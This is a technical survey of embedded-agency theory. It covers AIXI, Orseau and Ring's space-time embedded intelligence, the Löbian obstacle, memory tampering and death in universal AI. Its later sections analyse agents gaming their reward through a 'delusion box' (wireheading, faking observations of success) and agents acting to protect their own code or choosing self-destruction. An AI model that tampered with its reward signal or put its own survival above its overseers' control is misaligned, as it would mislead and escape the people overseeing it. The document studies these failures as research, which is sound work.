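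Training avoids enumerating every possible model by adjusting the parameters step by step. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ bits, far more than the 307 bits that an Earth-mass computer could search exhaustively. Because training tries only a tiny fraction of the possible settings, it doesn't prove that the result is the best model of its size.

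Turning the predictor into an agent the way AIXI does would mean adding explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far current agent software does this, and how far models learn to plan through reinforcement learning. They call their argument neither complete nor conclusive, because it assumes sufficiently expressive models and powerful optimisers. They also list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of current models.

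The choice of prior also remains a problem. AIXI's prior depends on the reference machine, while a pretrained model's expectations come largely from its training data. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much varied data as possible, but note that observing others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions, because the data may not show what the agent's own actions would cause.

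## Agents computed by their own environment

AIXI*tl* and bounded optimality account for computing time, but they still assume that the environment can't alter the agent's program and that running the program doesn't affect the environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped these assumptions one at a time. The resulting definition, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), ranks the possible starting contents of a computer's memory by what happens once the world begins to run them.

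### A bounded agent that rewrites itself

They start from Legg–Hutter intelligence, written one step at a time. The value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$ is

$$V(\pi, h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h a)\,\big[\,r + V(\pi, hae)\,\big],$$

where $a$ is the next action, $e$ is the next percept with its reward $r$, and $\xi$ is the universal prior's prediction of that percept. The formula averages over what could happen in the next step and then applies itself to the longer history. Orseau and Ring point out that a real agent built to this standard would compute forever and never act.

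They therefore add the fixed machine of bounded optimality. It has $\tilde t$ computing steps per interaction and $\tilde l$ bits of memory, which must hold both the program and everything it remembers. In each interaction, the current program $\pi_t$ reads the latest percept and outputs an action together with the next program, $\pi_{t+1}$. If the program runs out of time, the machine outputs a default.

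The program sees only the latest percept, so it has to store anything it learns in its successor. For example, the experimenting agent on the playground slide can start as a program that climbs once. Depending on whether the slide pays, it then replaces itself with a program that always climbs or one that always rests. The replacement needs no record of the first climb, because its code already reflects the result. The value becomes

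$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a, \pi_{t+1} \mid e_{t-1}) \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid h a)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(hae) + V(\pi_{t+1}, hae)\big].$$

A utility $u$ between 0 and 1 replaces the reward, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1 over all time steps. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each percept. The last term is now the successor's value, so a program's value depends on both the action and the replacement it chooses. The best starting program has the highest value among all programs within the limits. No general method can find this program, but the machine could run it.

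### A program the environment can overwrite

This agent can change its code, but its environment can't. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) had already considered environments that read and write the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. The space-embedded agent of the 2012 paper has such an environment. The agent proposes a successor $\pi'$, and the environment returns the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run next. That program may be the one the agent proposed, an engineer's improved version, or a block of zeros.

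Separate channels for actions and percepts are then unnecessary. The environment can read whatever the agent writes in its memory and can write any information there directly. With $h$ now listing the earlier programs, both installed and proposed, the value is

$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'} \pi_t(\pi') \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\pi_t\pi')\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h\pi_t\pi'\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h\pi_t\pi')\big].$$

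An agent of this kind can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI, AIXI*tl* and the Gödel machine can't do. Orseau and Ring allow a partial exception for the Gödel machine, because an outsider could submit new code with a proof that it is better, and the machine could check the proof and adopt the code.

Because the environment has access to the agent's code, it is also true that no agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the contents of its memory match that agent's code, and 1 forever otherwise. In this environment, that agent receives 1 less than every other agent at every step.

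Lattimore and Hutter's similar construction predicts a deterministic agent's next action, and a random agent can escape it. Randomness does not help against an environment that recognises the agent's code. Such an environment can also give opposite rewards to two agents that always act alike if one has an unused line in its code, even though the two programs count as the same policy. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes other environments, which can alter the agent's memory, where only random behaviour is optimal.

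The result doesn't prevent some program from having the highest average value. To recognise a program, an environment has to contain a description of it. If the shortest description is 1,000 bits long, a universal prior gives the hostile environment a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$ at most. That weight is probably far too low for a real AGI, because people can obtain a program's code and write an attack for it. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said he expected future AGIs to face a huge number of attempts to crack or modify them (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013).

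Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar idea to measure how well an agent reflects on itself. Their environments simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They propose measuring self-reflection by the agent's average performance across suitably well-behaved environments of this kind.

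### Letting the environment run the program

The space-embedded agent still uses none of its world's resources to compute, because a hypothetical device outside the world works out what each program does and delivers the answer at once. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game that this model can't represent. A box holds ten prizes, and an agent can take one with a simple action or all ten with an action that requires an extremely large amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

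Suppose one program does the calculation efficiently and another overheats the machine, but both would give the same answer at the same moment. They produce the same policy, so even bounded optimality treats them as equal, although the efficient program wins ten prizes and the other wins none. If no program can do the calculation without overheating the machine, the best program takes the single prize.

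To represent such cases, Orseau and Ring let the environment do the agent's computing. The environment's own dynamics now produce the proposed successor, which becomes one more state of the same memory. The proposal and the environment's reply then merge into a single step, which gives the final definition:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

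The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's memory at step $t$, including its program. The sequence $\pi_{<t}$ contains all earlier states, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes the present one.
- $\Pi$ is the set of all possible states, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains those of at most $\tilde l$ bits.
- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world turns the memory into $\pi_t$, given its earlier states. It covers the agent's computation, hardware faults and anything other people do to the machine.
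- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of the history up to step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of that step.
- $\pi^*$ is the best starting state.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give the same definition in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*: choose the starting state that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma_t u(\pi_{1:t})$.

The time limit $\tilde t$ has disappeared because the world determines how much computing the agent gets. A slow program gets less done before the world changes. The amount of computing can also depend on what the agent does, since it might cool its processor or move to a better computer.

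A limit on length has to remain because, without one, a longer program might always do better, and there may be no best starting program. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only to $\pi_1$, and the agent can later grow as large as the world allows. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary.

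AIXI's formula contains a maximum for every remaining cycle. The formula here has only one maximum, at the start, and everything after it is a sum over what the world might do. The agent still compares options and acts, but those processes are part of $\rho$, so the only choice in the definition is the programmers' choice of starting bits. In the MIRI interview, Orseau asks the reader to imagine a block of memory on some computer or robot and to look for its best initial configuration.

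### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with Conway's Game of Life, an unlimited grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, an on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. These rules are enough to build a working computer. They also allow gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid.

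The agent starts as a square of $\tilde l$ cells, and the cells around it can be in any state. Some pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", which gliders from outside may destroy. Utility is 1 at every step in which the heart is intact and 0 otherwise, so the best starting square is the one whose heart survives for the greatest expected number of steps.

A simple heart is a two-by-two block of on cells. Each cell has three on neighbours, so the block lasts forever if nothing disturbs it. If the heart is at the centre of an otherwise empty square of 100 cells, nothing from outside can affect it during the first four steps, because an influence can travel only one cell per step. In a square of a million cells, the heart is safe for the first 499 steps. Each extra ring of empty cells adds one safe step, so without a length limit there need not be a best square.

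After those safe steps, the best design depends on $\rho$. Suppose gliders travel in four directions equally often and destroy an unguarded heart with probability 1/1000 per step. The heart's expected lifetime is then about 1,000 steps, and a guard pattern that stops every glider from one direction raises it to about 1,333. The same guard would make the heart last forever if all the gliders came from the guarded side, but would make no difference if they all came from the opposite side.

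The best design also depends on the weights $\gamma_t$ and the utility function. If the weights count only the first four steps, the 100-cell square with a bare block is already optimal. If utility instead depends on the number of on cells in the whole grid, the agent should spread as far as it can, and protecting a heart may waste cells.

Orseau and Ring suggest that a large enough agent may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently to survive. *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* makes a stronger conjecture about a harder task. A designer sets the cells in a $10^{20}$ by $10^{20}$ corner of a $10^{30}$ by $10^{30}$ grid, and the remaining cells start at random. The goal is for the whole grid to look like a giant smiley face after $10^{60}$ steps. The essay proposes that any pattern able to do this would essentially be an AI.

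Several readers disagreed in the comments. Random regions soon settle into "ash", a scattering of small stable or oscillating patterns that is statistically the same everywhere, so if a routine can clear ash at all, a designer could write it into the corner in advance and the pattern would never have to learn anything. Nobody knew of such a routine when the essay appeared, but by October 2021 experiments had made one look more likely. Another reader doubted that a pattern could sense a glider early enough to build a defence in front of it. If that reader is right, the best protection for a heart may be a wall that is there from the start.

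These objections also apply to the name "space-time embedded intelligence". A high value means that a starting state suits its world, and in a simple, predictable world the best state may have no intelligence at all. Orseau says that the framework can describe stones. Intelligence is useful only if $\rho$ includes enough variety that the programmers can't prepare for every case.

No starting pattern can guarantee the smiley face. If the opposite corner contains the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees, and the rest of the grid is empty, the grid stays symmetrical forever and can never form a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. The essay therefore requires success in only 99 per cent of surroundings. Orseau and Ring use an expected value, which also allows for rare failures.

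### Where the agent ends

The starting square is clearly the agent at first, but the heart may later drift out of that square, or the agent's machinery may spread into cells that were once part of its surroundings. Orseau and Ring say that $\pi_t$ is then best understood as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates, which could be the whole environment.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise condition for a boundary between agent and environment. Its agents are automata inside a world that, like Life, applies the same local rule everywhere. If the outside world can affect an automaton's internal state over some number of steps only through its input cells, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory, interacting with a partially observed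 environment.

A fixed square of 100 cells has such a boundary if we count the ring of 44 cells around it as its input. But a glider that crosses the ring and destroys the heart then counts as ordinary input. We usually want a boundary around a thing that can move, grow and die, but this one surrounds a fixed place.

Copies make this harder. Orseau asks how anyone could identify an AGI as a single entity once it has duplicated itself and split across many computers and robots. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent may not have well-defined inputs and outputs if the world contains copies of it.

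Orseau and Ring's definition doesn't need to settle who the agent is, because the utility function specifies what matters. The designer must then write a utility function that can still find the heart after it has moved or changed. Soares gives the example of a machine that should make diamonds, defined by the arrangement of their carbon atoms. To score it, the designer must locate atoms in a model of the world whose physics may differ from what anyone expected.

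### Self-reference from outside and inside

An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this difficulty by evaluating every starting state of the agent from outside and selecting the one that achieves the highest value in the environment. The agent that starts in that state may reason about itself a great deal or not at all, depending on what works best.

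The same approach works for Emmy's choice between the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. An outside evaluator compares a world that starts with a program that takes the five to a world that starts with one that takes the ten. Both starting states are possible, so the evaluator never divides by zero. However, the ranking does not provide a procedure for Emmy herself to follow.

The difficulty returns when an agent inside the world uses the definition to choose its own successor. Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that changes its code only if it can prove that the result will be at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing. If the agent wants to install a successor that follows the same rule, it has to show that the successor's later changes will be good. To do that, the agent has to assume that whatever the successor proves is true.

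If both use the same formal theory, that assumption lets the theory prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that does so is inconsistent, so the agent could prove that any change was safe. Without the assumption, the agent can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal version. An agent wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave everything unchanged until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will still get pressed. Waiting therefore seems fine. The situation is the same at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

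One partial solution uses a series of theories, each of which can prove the next weaker one sound. An agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven rewrites. A better solution uses an infinite series in which each theory can prove the next one sound, but only for claims of a restricted form, such as the claim that the AI does not destroy the world before any given time. This permits unlimited rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted utility can take the required form if the utilities and weights are computable.

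### A precise goal for an unspecified world

Orseau and Ring write that their equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build an AGI in our world. The claim is plausible, since the definition covers every way the starting bits could affect the future, including overheating, theft of the computer, and upgrades by the agent or by someone else. Orseau and Ring concede that the definition may be a step backward from bounded optimality for narrow AI, because it hides the agent's actions inside $\rho$ and makes them harder to reason about.

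This generality is also the main objection to the definition. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that the definition seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau answered a similar complaint in the MIRI interview by attributing the difficulty to the real world. That is a fair defence of the definition's accuracy, but it doesn't help anyone compare two programs.

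Most of what the definition leaves unspecified is in $\rho$. Soares notes that the programmers must supply a distribution that already expresses their beliefs about the world, so the definition gives little guidance on how to form those beliefs. Hibbard adds that it includes no rule for calculating $\rho$ from observations, because it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, and suggest either a universal prior adjusted for everything we know or an accurate model of the real world. The universal prior would again depend on a reference machine, and an accurate model would require us to understand the world already.

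Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, uses the universal prior, interpreting each $\pi_t$ as the state of a brain and updating the prior on the present state. He concludes that someone in state $a$ should give the utility of another state $b$ a weight of roughly $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns a description of $a$ into one of $b$. He concedes that the prior also covers a vast number of things that aren't minds. His calculation leads to a theory of whose welfare matters but gives no way to tell which program to write.

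The definition also remains partly dualist, because it treats the programmers as free to install any starting bits, just as AIXI's formula treats the agent as free to take any action. But Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the world's initial conditions ultimately produce the program they write.

Lewandowski and colleagues make stronger assumptions, which let them prove more. They assume a world with uniform local rules and replace the open-ended utility function with a quantity they call interactivity. Interactivity is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. An agent that repeats one action scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple, and so does an agent that chooses its actions by tossing coins, because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

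Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and, in a version that measures complexity by the agent's own prediction errors, that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. They also tested neural networks that observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and larger ones sustained more of it, but the interactivity of standard nonlinear networks collapsed. These results apply to agents that seek interactivity, which is not what most people would build an AGI to do. The researchers only speculate that an agent able to sustain interactivity could also learn to pursue other goals.

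## Damage to the agent's hardware, memory and reward signal

Orseau and Ring's definition covers everything that can happen to a physical agent, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one kind of damage. AIXI is better for studying those effects because, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, it assumes that nothing in the environment overwrites its policy. Heat, radiation, false memories and a manipulated reward signal each challenge a different part of the dualistic model, and some do much more harm than others.

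### Heat from thinking

In the Heating Up game, Soares's box of prizes with a thermometer, an agent must reverse a hash to win all ten prizes, which is extremely slow. Soares argues that AIXI is not equipped for this game because it does not model itself as something that hardware computes, so it does not account for the possibility that thinking for longer might set off the thermometer. When Soares announced the report in 2015, a reader asked whether a computer that could sense its own heat might learn about the danger from its observations.

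Wyeth (2025) develops that objection in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. Any physical version of AIXI is an approximation. If it controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn what tends to follow long computations, including the loss of the prizes. If it doesn't, the game is unfair to it, but it can still predict from experience of similar situations that it will heat up.

The reply shows that AIXI can learn about heat, but an agent that predicts the loss of the prizes may still be unable to prevent it. AIXI*tl* runs every remaining candidate program in every cycle, whatever action it takes. If this produces enough heat to trigger the thermometer, AIXI*tl* can learn that the prizes always vanish, but it won't get even the one prize that a program that produces less heat would have taken.

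### Corrupted actions and the anvil

Wyeth proposes a harder version in which overheating makes the hardware malfunction, so that the agent takes actions it didn't intend. In a simpler example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave.

Suppose the robot earns 0.3 each time it sweeps the corridor. In a radioactive room, sealing a leaking drum earns 1 and leaving it open earns 0. The robot always decides to seal the drum, but on 80 per cent of visits the radiation changes its action and it leaves the drum open. A visit therefore earns 0.2 on average, so the robot should stay in the corridor.

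If AIXI's history records the actions the robot actually took, every "seal" in it earned 1 and every "leave" earned 0, so AIXI correctly learns that sealing earns 1. It values a visit by taking the maximum over its own future actions, so it assumes it will seal the drum, values the room at 1 and goes back in. More visits only confirm that sealing earns 1. Wyeth attributes this to AIXI planning its decisions without predicting them. The universal prior gives probabilities to percepts, given the actions, but nothing in the formula gives probabilities to the actions.

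The anvil problem is a case where this mistake could destroy the agent. An AIXI in a robot body might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because none of its hypotheses represents its decisions as depending on a computer inside the world. *The Problem with AIXI* lists "immortalism" among the signs that AIXI is Cartesian, or dualistic.

Hutter answers that people have long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. This comparison omits pain, which teaches people to protect their bodies whatever they believe about souls. A designer could lower AIXI's reward whenever its sensors register damage, and AIXI would learn to avoid small injuries before it understood them. It would still have to extrapolate from injuries it had survived to fatal ones.

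### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter also devised a variant of AIXI that can learn about corrupted actions. Wyeth calls it hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics. It ignores the record of its past actions and keeps only its percepts. At every step it works out again what it would have decided at each earlier step:

$$a^*_t = \pi\big(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties, $e_i$ is the percept of cycle $i$, and $a^*_i$ is the recomputed decision.

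The robot's recomputed history contains "seal" on every visit, followed by a reward of 1 on 20 per cent of visits and 0 on the others. AIXI learns from this history to expect a reward of about 0.2 per visit, so the robot stays in the corridor.

Wyeth has proved a general version of this. For any rule $f$ that alters the agent's actions, hardened AIXI has the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI would have in a modified version of the environment that applies $f$ internally. If $f$ is computable, the modified environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses. Hardened AIXI therefore handles corrupted actions as well as AIXI handles any other feature of the world, but a dogmatic prior can still ruin its performance. The extra computation grows over time, since at step 1,000 the agent has to recompute about 1,000 decisions.

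This suggests that engineers could address the anvil problem by first interfering with the agent's processor in small, reversible ways. Ordinary AIXI would treat the altered actions as if someone else had briefly chosen them, and would learn nothing from the interference about how its environment works. Hardened AIXI would find that its decisions had stopped having their usual effects, in a pattern that matched the physics of the processor. It could then infer that dropping an anvil on the processor would make the failure permanent.

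Wyeth expects this to work but has not proved it for real approximations, which improve with more computing power. Such an agent might recompute its past decisions, find better ones, and mistake its old errors for corruption. Self-reflective AIXI, a later design of his, predicts its own actions as well as its percepts and needs no hardening.

### Altered memories

Hardened AIXI depends on an accurate memory of its percepts. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite an agent's memory but not its code. The agent can detect some changes by recomputing its decisions. If its memory contains an action it would not have taken after the recorded observations, the memory is false.

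This test misses other changes. For example, an environment can let the memory grow by ten entries, delete the last five, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken. After 1,000 steps, the agent has a consistent memory of about 500 steps and no sign that the environment has rewritten it 100 times.

With a reliable clock, an agent could detect missing entries in its memory but not substituted ones. For example, a prediction-seeking agent, whose utility comes from predicting its observations correctly, might be in a world that always shows 0 or in one that always shows 1. In each world its behaviour eventually becomes simple enough for a program to compute. A hostile environment can then prepare both histories and swap one for the other at every step. Orseau and Ring argue that the same attack works on AIXI, because AIXI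 stops exploring in some environments. Encrypting the memory would help only in worlds that give the agent a way to write to it.

They think a knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool. No program can keep predicting its actions, so an environment could make only finitely many undetected changes. They acknowledge that this argument has a gap, because an environment might transform the true history into a consistent false one without predicting anything.

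An unreliable memory can also make randomness necessary. Suppose the environment gives an agent the same memory before its second and third actions. From then on, repeating the second action earns 0 and leaves the memory unchanged, while any other action earns 1. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it earns nothing from the third action on, however much it computes. An agent that chooses at random among $n$ actions earns $1 - 1/n$ per step on average, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten. (Orseau and Ring give the average as $1/n$, which is correct only for two actions.) This environment doesn't depend on the agent's code, so it is a more ordinary danger than environments that detect and punish one particular program.

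An agent that knows its memory may be false can't be sure even of the time. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring give a memory $m$ the probability

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m}\gamma_t.$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, the inner sum covers the steps at which $q$ produces the memory $m$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the time weights $\gamma_t$. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, counting from step 1, an environment that always produces $m$ gives $m$ a probability of 1, while one that produces it only at step 10 gives it about 0.001. This biases the agent toward thinking it is young. Some bias is unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many steps can't add up to 1.

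Actions create a further circularity, because the agent needs to know its past to choose a policy, but that past depends on the policy it followed. Orseau and Ring avoid this by averaging over all possible sequences of actions, and they suspect that no perfect, canonical solution exists.

### The delusion box

An agent can also corrupt its own senses. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* models this with a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent can give the box a program, which the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it.

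A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Suppose it believes with probability $P$ that the box exists, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if it would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

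$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

The agent has to be about 67 per cent sure of the box if honest work yields 0.5, and about 91 per cent sure if it yields 0.9.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If the real task takes ten steps but the box can display a convincing success in three, cheating is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, where $P$ is the probability the agent assigns to the box working, and doing the task is worth at most $2^{-10}$. Cheating is therefore worth at least as much as doing the task if $P$ is 1/128 or more.

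A prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show a sequence it can predict. The knowledge-seeking agent can't reach its goal this way, because observations it wrote itself can't rule out any hypotheses about the world behind the box.

The paper then lets the environment overwrite the agent's code as well, which gives the agent something to lose:

| Agent | Use of the box | When it can lose its code |
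|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Sets its reward to 1 and keeps its other observations | Behaves like an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Displays the observations that count as success | May look for a safe place to use the box, or pursue the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence | Needs information to survive, but information brings errors |
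| Knowledge-seeking | Doesn't rely on it | Protects its code so that it can go on learning |

The result for the reward-seeking agent comes from a special case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" program that makes the box show a reward of 0. An optimal agent then earns 1 exactly when its code is intact, so maximising reward and preserving the code are the same task. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly, but they argue for most of these claims informally.

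They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an AGI. It is the only one of the four agents that the box doesn't divert from its designed purpose. However, that purpose is to learn, and few people would build an AGI only to learn.

Wireheading is an agent's direct stimulation of its own reward signal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends keeping ordinary goals but calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw inputs. If the cleaning robot's utility is the number of sealed drums in its model, and the model includes the delusion box, a false picture of sealed drums does not increase its utility.

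The model has to be accurate, but the paper argues that agents with inaccurate models have simpler ways to fail. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is fair, but accuracy isn't sufficient, because the utility function must also identify the drums in a model that the agent built for itself. Soares raised the same difficulty about diamonds.

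### Death as missing probability

AIXI's prior contains something like a concept of death, though not an explicit one. Some programs in the prior stop producing percepts, and no general method can identify and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. A distribution with this property is called a semimeasure.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability, the amount by which the probabilities of the possible next percepts fall short of 1, as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the only two possible percepts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the chance of death is 0.2. This interpretation is natural because an agent that receives no further percepts takes no further actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly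 as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0.

Because death has an implicit reward of 0, subtracting a constant from every other reward can make an agent prefer to die. Suppose an agent can either stand still for a reward of 0.6 per step or jump off a cliff and die. It stands still, since 0.6 is more than 0. In most of reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change which policy is best, because every policy's value would fall by the same amount. Here, standing still would be worth −0.4 per step while death would still be worth 0, so the agent would jump. If the designer had modelled death as an explicit state with a reward of 0, that reward would fall to −1 too, and the agent would not jump.

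Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could exploit this effect. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent would pose risks of its own.

They also show that surviving makes AIXI more confident that it is safe. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that produce the same percepts with the same relative frequencies, one safe and one with a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9. After 50 steps that world has a weight of about 0.5 per cent, even if it is the true one and the danger has never changed. This is sound Bayesian reasoning. If 1,000 agents started in each world, all 1,000 would be alive in the safe one and about five in the risky one, but those five would be just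 as confident of their safety. As AIXI continues to survive, its estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero, whatever the real risk.

The confidence applies only to the actions AIXI takes. If it never jumps off the cliff, it never gets evidence about the fall, so it can keep believing that the fall would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

The death interpretation assumes that missing probability is related to physical destruction. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument for this connection. A program that simulates an anvil falling on the agent could keep outputting black camera images forever, and a program that simulates a perfectly safe world could stop producing output.

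One proposal treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. If two possible percepts have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the first could have any probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and the second takes up the rest. The agent considers every way of distributing the missing 0.2 and values a policy by its lowest expected utility among them. This value is a Choquet integral, an average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

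When 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst future is one with zero reward forever. The two interpretations then give the same values, so the standard AIXI behaves as before. In other cases the two can give different values. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 2, but each use of action 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$.

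| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

If the interaction ends in death, the agent receives no further reward, so action 1 is better. If the agent is merely ignorant, action 2 looks better, because the worst case is a reward of 1, the lowest in this environment, at every later step.

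Treating the gap as ignorance also removes the effect of adding a constant to every reward. On the cliff, with rewards between −1 and 0, the worst possible future after a jump is −1 at every step. Standing still at −0.4 is better, so the agent no longer jumps. However, its behaviour now depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the list in the example above included a reward of 0 that the environment never gave, the value of always taking action 2 would fall back to 0.67.

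Wyeth and Hutter's definition also works without rewards. The designer can assign a utility directly to each history, provided the utility is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future have little effect on it. Without this condition there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an agent's utility is $1 - 1/t$ when it first acts at step $t$, it can always do better by waiting one more step.

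Another advantage is computability. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the agent's value from below, with estimates that only rise toward the true value. The death interpretation doesn't generally allow this when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter note that this advantage doesn't directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI.

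They also admit that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst. Another option is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which roughly means ignoring the programs that have stopped. That would avoid the pessimism but discard any warning of death that the missing probability contained.

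## Learning about a world that contains the learner

Theorems guarantee that AIXI's predictions become accurate only if one of its hypotheses is true, regardless of how it treats missing probability. None of its hypotheses is true when the world contains AIXI or an equally powerful agent. Several researchers have looked for agents that can learn about a world that contains them. These researchers still assume unlimited computation and give up only the separation between agent and world.

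### The grain of truth

An agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight, however small, to the process that generates the agent's history. Theorists call such a learning problem realizable. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the agent's probability for any history is at least $2^{-20}$ times the probability under the true hypothesis, because the agent's probability is a weighted sum over its hypotheses. If the agent loses $-\log_2 q$ bits each time it gave probability $q$ to what happened next, its total loss is at most 20 bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true hypothesis. This limit holds however long the history gets, so the agent's probabilities have to approach the true ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stresses that this works even when the future is unlike the past, as when other agents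 in the world are also learning.

A world that contains the agent's own calculation can break the condition that the true world has positive weight. Such a world could contain a machine that computes the agent's probability for the next bit and then outputs whichever bit the agent gives lower probability. The agent's log loss is then at least one bit per step. After 21 steps, the total exceeds 20 bits, which is the most the agent could lose if this world had a weight of $2^{-20}$. The same argument rules out every other positive weight. Adding more hypotheses doesn't help, because the machine can run the agent's new calculation and again output the less likely bit.

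AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those environments contains its equal. It may still predict well in a world that does, but no theorem guarantees this.

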